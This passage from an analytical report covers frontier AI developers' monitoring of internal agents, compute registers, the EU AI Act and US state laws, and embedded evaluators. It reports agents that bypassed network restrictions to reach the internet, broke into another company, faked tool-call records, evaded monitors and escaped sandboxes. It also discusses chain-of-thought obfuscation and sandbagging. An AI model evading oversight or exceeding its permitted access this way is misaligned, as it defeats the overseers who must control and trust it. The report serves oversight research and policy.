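| Second stage dismisses 90% of false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 54 hours |
| First stage flags more (99% recall, 1% false alarms), and second stage dismisses 99% | 8.9 | 100 | 8% | 54 hours |

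A good second stage reduces the review from a large department's work to roughly one person's, but it misses nearly one more real incident a day. It may also perform worse than its designers expect, because the false alarms it receives are transcripts that the first stage had already flagged as suspicious, which is the reason for the third arrangement. The fourth shows why a developer might deliberately make the first stage oversensitive. More real incidents reach staff, although the second stage has to examine ten times as many transcripts.

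The second stage can also dismiss a real incident because it accepts the agent's explanation, as AI reviewers did in the investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. If it passed on only half of the true alerts, staff would see 4.5 of the ten incidents, and publishing the first stage's 90% recall would be misleading.

A developer therefore needs to test the whole process, from the transcript to the person who decides what to do. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring how many real incidents the new ones miss. OpenAI's August documents do not give the new system's recall or false-alarm rate.

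### The run that did not stop

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model was training on a search task that asked about a person who had published a blog post. OpenAI meant the agent to use a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other routes and eventually found a gap in the network restrictions. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot and, after a successful test, sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from its task.

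According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half more hours until staff stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's own report on the incident, also describes the failed stop and the two and a half hours.

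The incident therefore lasted at most about 168 minutes from the start of the activity, and roughly 150 of those minutes came after a person acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe, the run continued for about two hours after the August rule would have required a pause.

OpenAI says the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff may have assumed that a system designed to halt dangerous runs would have halted this one if it were dangerous. In that case, the automatic stop made the human response worse than it would have been without automation. The August plan would not have helped, because it was to end evaluations when nobody answered a page, and here someone answered within minutes. A simple improvement would be to include in each page whether the job is still running, which the cluster's scheduler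 already records.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. That is fair for the network restrictions and the automatic stop, but the monitoring worked much better than before the breach, when agents' unauthorised internet access had continued for weeks. The consequences were also far smaller, since this time the agent questioned a chatbot and did not break into another company.

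The agent did this even though the reward signal in the run already penalised it. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model was able to reach the internet, and monitoring did detect it, but detection alone did not stop the run.

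The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, after the pause, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1 and announced this on October 23. A company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models restarted after security fixes and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems. The statement does not mention evaluations, which the pause had also covered.

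Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it addressed the weaknesses they used. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. These attacks do not replace a test of the automatic stop, which failed in September. OpenAI could test it by triggering the stop on real training jobs without warning and timing how long they take to end.

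### Chain of thought as evidence

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which giving monitors access to the agents' reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. In the example with ten incidents a day, monitors would catch about three more each day.

Later models may be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. When OpenAI prompted Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, the model could evade even monitors designed to detect this.

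Astra did this because OpenAI asked it to, so the result is not evidence that the model hides its reasoning unprompted. But it weakens one argument for trusting the chain of thought, which is that models need to write out their plans for difficult tasks and can't easily disguise them. A transcript that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when it comes from Astra than when a similar one comes from GPT-5.6.

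Training can reduce the value of this evidence further, which is why Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the model mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and a grader that relies on the reasoning can't distinguish the two. Charnock and colleagues report that a configuration error at Anthropic nonetheless made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

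OpenAI's plans raise the same issue. OpenAI says in its technical report that it will use reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour in more of its reinforcement learning, but it does not specify whether those models will be given the chain of thought. If they are, the training could gradually make the monitors less useful. Reward models given only the agent's actions and results may miss misbehaviour that is obvious from its reasoning.

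OpenAI's August 18 post describes monitoring as one of three safeguards. The others are alignment training, which should make harmful actions less likely, and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. The monitors don't depend entirely on the chain of thought, since the first stage inspects the model's internal activity and the later stages also examine its actions. The September 20 incident gives some support for using several safeguards, because the monitors noticed the agent after the security measures had failed.

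Having several safeguards helps much less if one weakness can defeat more than one of them. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

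An agent that used such a weakness could escape notice even if its chain of thought were honest, because the monitor would never receive the transcript. One way to detect this would be to have each sandbox count the commands it runs and compare the total with the number that reached the monitor. A difference of several hundred would justify stopping the agent and finding out what it had done.

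## What regulators and outside evaluators can see

METR and Redwood Research have so far had to take OpenAI's word that it fixed the monitoring weaknesses they reported in October 2026. Outsiders often have to trust developers in this way because nearly everything they know about a developer's compute and internal agents comes from records the developer controls. New laws require some disclosure, companies volunteer a little more, and a few evaluators have begun to work inside the companies.

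### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

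The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters because large runs can reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP quickly. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a run would take about 18 days, and a cluster ten times as fast would need less than two. Developers choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so they should usually know in advance that a model will meet the threshold. They can argue in the notification that the model is not especially capable. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

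The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process and data, and on the computing resources and energy it consumed. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, can request the documentation. The Commission keeps what it obtains confidential, so the public sees the compute and energy figures only if the developer releases them.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers may estimate training compute from hardware records or by counting the model's operations. PPC Land and Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, both give the permitted error as 30%, and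 Mondaq adds that developers must keep records of their method. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within 30% of a true figure of 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in full. It can request information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that do not may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

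### How counting choices move a model across the line

A legal threshold gives developers a reason to count narrowly. Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the compute a developer spends on a project, with a few exceptions. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice can matter:

| Work counted | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
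| Final training run | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Discarded branches | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 16.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

A developer that counted only the final run would be 20% below the threshold, while one that counted every row would be 65% above it. If the teacher were another company's open model, Casper and colleagues would leave out the last row, because the developer did not pay for that compute and often could not find out how much was used. They suggest that regulators still count a resource the developer itself released openly in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model to remove its compute from the total.

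They also recommend an itemised report that auditors can check, and a separate threshold for cost. A developer can lower its compute by buying human-written data instead of generating data with a model, but this raises its costs.

The Commission has already closed part of the gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, developers who make a smaller model by distilling or compressing a larger one must also count the larger model's compute. But a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

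These choices matter most for models near the threshold, since the largest frontier models are so far above 10²⁵ FLOP that any reasonable method would include them. But a total for each model still leaves out much of what happens on a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a regulator who knew the size of every final run would still not have known how the company used most of that compute. Even the broad count that Casper and colleagues propose is hard to apply to basic research, which may contribute to several models or to none.

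### State laws on internal use

American state laws address the risks of using models inside the company more than how much compute a developer uses. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a risk management framework that covers "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as substantially identical. Under both laws, developers should review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

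Developers must also report on these risks "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". In California, the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A quarterly schedule is slow enough that a model could go through its whole internal-only period between two summaries. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview internally by February 24, 2026 and announced it on April 7.

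Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A developer has to describe its plan and follow it. A company that promised in its framework to monitor only its coding agents could therefore leave its cyber evaluations unmonitored without breaking that promise. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed in July because its cyber evaluations were unmonitored.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Delaney and colleagues. The limit drops to 24 hours when someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the 15 days run from discovery. The rule therefore doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months. If it counts as a critical safety incident, a report two weeks after Anthropic found it would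 have been on time. California can share incident reports with other state bodies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

Illinois' SB 315 (2026), as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, goes further by requiring a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer's published framework must also describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". An auditor could compare a company's stated safeguards with its records, which the public cannot do.

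### Models that never leave the company

The laws differ in how far they reach a model that is never released, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach:

| Duty | Does it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|
| EU notification and documentation | Unclear: it depends on how the company uses the model |
| Framework on internal use (California and New York) | Yes |
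| Regular reports on internal-use risk (California and New York) | Yes |
| Public report on a new model (California) | No: the duty arises when third parties get access |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Possibly: the duty falls on the developer and does not wait for a release |

California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before making the model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that kept its best model to itself would still have to send risk summaries to the state, but would not have to publish a report on that model.

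It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover models used only inside a company. The rules apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Commission counts internal use as doing so if it is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects people's rights in the EU. A private model that handles customers' requests would probably qualify. One that only helps researchers design the next model might not, but a company would struggle to argue that a model was inessential if it wrote most of the code for a product on sale.

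The Code of Practice sets clearer requirements for companies that sign it. They must tell the AI Office how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The AI Office considers serious incidents to include major cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

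These rules might apply to the Hugging Face breach. The breach involved a model on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a European regulator has a stronger argument for asking about it than if only the research model had been involved.

### What developers tell the public

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their internal use of models. One company reported having no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same risk-management effort as for a public release. Companies variously said that outsiders had tested their models before, partly before or after broad internal use.

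Only one company in the survey ticked the option of logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. None ticked the option of analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity, though some wrote their own answers or left the question blank. OpenAI referred to its public safety framework, which called for extra safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since greatly expanded their monitoring, so the survey is a poor guide to current practice, but it is still evidence of how recently some of these safeguards were optional.

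Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a more regular set of disclosures. They cover models that companies use for sensitive internal work even if the public can use them too, which is sensible, since a released model may have far more access inside the company than outside it. They would ask developers to disclose, among other things:

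- what share of internal inference goes to these models, averaged over a month
- whether the models usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews
- which safeguards apply and how the company has tested them
- roughly how many employees have access

The second and third items would help a good deal in judging whether people can still follow the work. But the example list includes which monitoring systems a company has, not how much activity they cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a later paper with the same lead author, reports that developers do not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI's figure of more than 99.9% is a partial exception because it covers only coding agents. A useful disclosure would give the fraction monitored for each kind of work, including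 evaluations and training, and the total activity in each.

Published safety arguments can also look stronger than they are. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to unpublished material and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument. Someone reading the report alone would therefore have had difficulty judging how good the evidence was, though METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high.

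Speaking to reporters about AI companies in September, Alan Chan, the GovAI researcher who led the work on measuring research automation, said, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." He was concerned that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models internally (Gioino, 2026).

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a more direct approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered February and March and involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, shared unpublished information about how they used those models, and answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, but it removed some supporting material without marking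 each omission.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. METR did not report that any had done so. In July, about two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems without OpenAI's knowledge, which makes the conclusion look reasonable in hindsight.

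METR also found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute use. This is evidence against the assumption, made by Chan and colleagues among others, that companies track it meticulously. Good records of chip use matter for safety as well as cost because a rogue deployment needs chips. If a developer cannot match each busy chip to an authorised job, agents may be able to use its hardware without authorisation for longer before anyone notices.

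The report also drew on a closer inspection at Anthropic in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring agents. The system did not cover activity outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed "subagents", the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work. The tester also found a flaw that could cause the system to mislabel an agent's activity and leave it unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the finished model from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

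Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. Published accounts of the exercise do not mention any test of what happened after the monitor raised an alert, so they do not show whether people would have responded in time.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

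The projects made public since then include METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, its agreed investigation of Anthropic's break-ins, and the pilot review at OpenAI. They give outsiders far more access than they had a year ago, but each has a limited subject and is narrower than the continuing presence Amodei described.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out what such a team should inspect:

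| Subject | What evaluators would try to establish | Records and systems they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor coverage | Whether important agent activity, including evaluations and subagents, reaches a monitor | Live monitoring system, coverage figures, rules for choosing between strong and weak monitors |
| Monitor accuracy | Whether monitors flag harmful behaviour, and how often they raise false alarms | Flagged transcripts, the developer's own test results |
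| Response | Whether alerts reach the right person in time | Alert queues, discarded alerts, incident logs |
| Permissions | Whether agents can obtain tools, data or compute beyond what their task needs | Credentials, access records, compute tracking |
| Training | Whether bad tendencies develop during a run | Intermediate checkpoints, a random sample of training tasks |

The third row may be the most valuable, since staff at OpenAI saw an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and misjudged it. It is also the least tested, because Anthropic's March pilot examined coverage and accuracy, and the six-day investigation at OpenAI focused on what the agents did.

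Access to intermediate checkpoints would be new for most outside evaluators, who usually test one version of a model shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of responses that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning. A test of the final model could reveal the higher rate but not when or why it rose. In the worst case, a model might show signs of scheming in its written output halfway through training and later stop showing them, so evaluators would see fewer signs in the released version than in earlier checkpoints.

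The paper recommends a continuous presence because developers change their models, tools and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to take unresolved concerns to the company's board. The most serious concerns could go to a government body.

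### Secrecy, security and independence

Developers are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, since an evaluator in the office may overhear a conversation or see research unrelated to the assignment. The usual remedies include escorts, company laptops, limits on taking notes away and a waiting period before joining a competitor. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under such terms could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. This is probably true of each individual, but evaluators still add to the number of people who know the secrets.

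Publishing figures carries a different risk, because a sudden rise in the compute a company reserves for internal models could reveal a new project or encourage rivals to speed up. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing rounded shares, delaying publication by a few months, or giving exact figures only to regulators. Anthropic has published how much of its research compute went to safety, which suggests that some figures are less sensitive than companies might claim. But it also redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research pace.

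Working on site is clearly more secure than remote access, which may require a developer to send credentials over the internet. What the evaluators learn is harder to contain, and details of a company's network restrictions would help an attacker. The results so far still favour giving access. Anthropic's March pilot and the later review at OpenAI both found weaknesses in monitoring, and the companies had the chance to fix them before describing them publicly.

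Legal exposure is a harder problem. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared about a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may likewise create evidence for a lawsuit, which a less careful rival can avoid by refusing them. A voluntary system may therefore attract the more careful companies, which need it least. California is already suing OpenAI over its safety measures, so company lawyers will take this risk seriously. Agreements can require evaluators to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material, but Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk.

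The objection about independence is the hardest to answer. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on the result. Evaluators who work off site could also review the findings, in case those on site grow too friendly with the company's staff. These measures protect well against bribery and familiarity, but they do little for an evaluator who worries that a harsh report will end its access.

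A legal right of entry, which bank and nuclear inspectors already have, would remove most of that worry. Illinois comes closest for AI, because it requires large developers to have an audit every year, even if they disliked the last one. But the developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, so an auditor might still hesitate to upset a client. Another limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with the law, and many of the law's requirements relate to the developer's own framework. If that framework barely covers monitoring, an auditor could approve the company without reading any transcripts.

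## What complete records of compute and experiments would require

An auditor can check only what a developer has recorded. Safety staff would need six things to know what a cluster's jobs consumed and what the models inside them did. No developer is known to have all six, but OpenAI has built parts of most of them since the Hugging Face breach. These include Control Room, which registers research jobs and can cut them off from the models they use.

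| Component | What it would reveal | In use at OpenAI by November 2026 | Only proposed, or not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of runs and checkpoints | Which jobs and model copies exist, and who is responsible | Registration of research jobs that need output from a model | A family tree of all checkpoints, and a comparison with chip use |
| Identity for each agent | Which agent took an action | A job identifier on every request to a model | An identifier for each agent that every tool records |
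| Protected logs | What happened, even if an agent tried to hide it | Stored transcripts | Write-once storage for all agents' transcripts |
| Measured coverage | How much activity monitors examine, and how much they miss | Random re-checks of activity that passed the first screening | Coverage figures for each kind of work |
| Planted events | How often monitors and staff catch a known event | A replay of the July breach | Blind tests that include the human response |
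| Rehearsed stop | How long a job continues after an order to stop | A cut-off within 35 seconds, by OpenAI's account | Results of unannounced drills |

### A register of runs and checkpoints

A register would list every run with its owner, purpose, code version and starting checkpoint. It would also include the checkpoint inventory that OpenAI's staff needed when they shut down the research model in July.

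OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, a job's code requests a unique identifier when the job starts and sends it with every request for model output. Before generating any output, the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. OpenAI also continuously sweeps its infrastructure for jobs that run a model without registering, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

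Control Room covers jobs that need output from a model, so it would have no record of a cryptocurrency miner, which needs none. A complete register would have to combine Control Room's entries with the scheduler's.

The register would also have to track a model's influence on other models. Under OpenAI's September training guidelines, developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects of its outputs (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Tracking this influence is much harder than listing copies, because the register would need to link a model to every model trained on data it wrote or on grades it gave to another model's answers.

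At ByteDance's rate of about 8,000 jobs a day, a register with 10 kilobytes per job would grow by 80 megabytes a day, which costs almost nothing to store. But if researchers took two minutes to fill in each entry, they would together lose 267 hours of work a day. The software that launches jobs should therefore fill in nearly everything and leave only the purpose to the researcher.

### Checking the register against the chips

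A developer can test whether its register is complete by comparing it with hardware telemetry. Whenever the telemetry shows that a chip was busy, the register should show a job that had permission to use it at that time.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators provides 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. With invented figures for the rest, one day's ledger might look like this:

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share |
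|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 2,400,000 | 100% |
| Idle | 240,000 | 10% |
| Failed or under repair | 96,000 | 4% |
| Used by registered jobs | 2,040,000 | 85% |
| Unexplained | 24,000 | 1% |

If the chips are H100s running at 40% of their peak rate, the unexplained 1% could perform

24,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP.

This is more than three times the compute of the largest trial run Meta used to plan Llama 3. At the same rate, a hidden training run would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Agents could do a lot in much less time. The unexplained hours equal 1,000 chips running around the clock, or 125 eight-chip servers. If each server could support 50 agents at once, together they could support 6,250, about five times as many as took part in OpenAI's message board.

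Most gaps of this size would have an ordinary explanation. If the cluster runs 8,000 jobs a day on 100 chips each, and the register misses 1.8 minutes of setup at the start of every job, that alone accounts for 24,000 chip-hours a day. Investigators can distinguish setup time from a hidden job by sorting the gap by chip, because setup time is spread over thousands of machines, whereas a hidden job would usually keep the same chips busy for hours. Sorting by chip would also reveal jobs too small to show up in the total, as the mining at Alibaba may have been.

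The comparison is useful only if the two records are independent. If a developer calculates busy hours from the scheduler's own entries, the ledger will always balance. Power readings are a weak substitute, since Meta runs meaningless arithmetic on waiting GPUs to keep them busy. Meta's published systems collect both kinds of record, so the comparison should need little new hardware. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute, so it would still take work at some companies.

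Only records of agents' actions can show what a registered job did, because a compute ledger can balance perfectly without that information. Suppose staff register an evaluation that uses 10,000 accelerator-hours, and its agents spend 1,000 of those hours attacking another company. The ledger would still record 10,000 hours of authorised evaluation. ExploitGym was an authorised evaluation, so the attack on Hugging Face need not have left any gap in the ledger. A developer could compare each job's compute use with its forecast, but research jobs often overrun for ordinary reasons.

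### An identity for each agent

Control Room's identifier identifies a job, which can contain thousands of agents. Even if investigators had known that a request came from ExploitGym, they would have had tens of thousands of agents to choose from.

A fuller identity would include the job, the checkpoint, the individual agent and the agent that started it. Every service the agent used, such as a package server or a code repository, would record that identity with each action. An investigator who found a strange file could then open the transcript of the agent that wrote it. METR and Redwood Research had to search the transcripts to match messages to their authors.

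The main burden is engineering time, because every internal service has to accept short-lived credentials for individual agents instead of a shared account. Individual credentials also let the developer limit each agent's permissions, for instance by allowing it to download packages but not upload files. OpenAI has moved in this direction by removing some shared services and reducing standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it does not need them (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

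Researchers have made some progress on linking requests to the hardware that processes them. Sisodia describes TRUFFLD, a research tool that traces each request from the inference engine to the operations on individual GPUs, including across machines. Its developers built it to find slow or failing steps and tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model. If the traces also recorded which agent made each request, an AI developer could attribute each accelerator-hour of inference to the agent that used it.

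### Logs that agents cannot change

OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts in write-once accounts, where software can add records but not alter them later (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The recommendation would cover agents in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal deployment (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice.

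Write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives, so it would have preserved the false records of tool calls found in some transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. The developer therefore also needs a recorder outside the agent's sandbox that logs which commands actually ran.

Storing transcripts costs far less than having a model read them. Anthropic's September search covered about 481 million transcripts. If each contained 100,000 tokens at four bytes per token, they would fill about 190 terabytes. Storing them would cost less than $4,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, while having a model read all 48 trillion tokens once would cost about $4.8 million at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens. Screenshots, copied files and backups would add to the storage bill, but even if they raised it a hundredfold, a month of storage would still cost far less than one complete reading.

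A developer that cannot review all its records should therefore still keep them for at least a year or two, so that it can search them when it learns what to look for. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes a similar minimum, in which companies would log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything worrying.

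### Measuring coverage and testing with known events

OpenAI says it now monitors every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation, as well as internal use of Codex (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The register would help staff test this claim by listing the jobs whose commands should have reached a monitor. In August, OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitored (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

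Coverage is also less useful if the monitor misses problems in the activity it examines. For some activity, OpenAI first uses activation classifiers (probes), then sends a random 5% of the items they clear to a more careful AI reviewer (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*). If the probes cleared one million items and the reviewer found three problems among the 50,000 it re-checked, the best estimate would be that the probes had missed 60 problems in total, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175.

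That sample provides no information about problems the reviewer overlooks. This matters because OpenAI sends frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions to the reviewer without using the probes.

Planted events are a better test of rare problems. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running, and Business Today reports that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it is unclear when the 30 minutes began. In OpenAI's earlier timeline, agents reached the internet 77 hours before the breach, so an alert half an hour later would have come about 76 hours ahead. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape.

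A replay uses an event that the monitors' designers already knew about, and it does not show whether a person woken at night would understand the alert, which was the weak point in June. A blind test would place a staged incident in an ordinary run without telling the monitoring team or the responders. If they caught 45 of 50 staged incidents, the true detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%.

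Each test takes responders away from other work and may interrupt a real experiment, but 50 tests a year, each occupying four people for two hours, would take only 400 staff hours. OpenAI already has realistic attempts it could use as tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape its research environment. The company could count how many of those attempts set off an alert and measure how long staff took to respond.

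### A stop that staff have practised

When a person or monitor orders a job to stop, Control Room blocks all further requests from that job to any model. OpenAI put this control in the inference engines because researchers often change their jobs' code, while nearly all research uses the same few inference systems. A faulty experiment therefore loses access to models even if it keeps running.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly reuses earlier permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If 1,200 agents each made a decision every 80 seconds, they could make 525 more decisions in 35 seconds, and 135,000 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued after a person saw the alert.

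The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Other programs in the job may keep running after the job loses access to the model, as CIOL notes in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A command already running could finish deleting files, and Control Room could not reach code left on an outside server. If an agent has started another job under a separate identifier, responders need to know the two jobs are related so they can stop both. A drill should include all of these cases.

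CIOL also reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or stopped jobs by mistake. Without this information, the 35-second figure is only a claim about how the system is designed to work, and it is hard to know how much ordinary research the system interrupts.

The system also adds a new way for research to stop. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject every request until it is restored, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If 30% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster depended on those requests, each hour of the outage would waste 30,000 accelerator-hours. Rejecting requests is still safer, because otherwise anyone who disabled Control Room could keep a dangerous job running.

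### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

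The guidelines ask for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. Each claim would depend on particular records:

| Claim in the safety case | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
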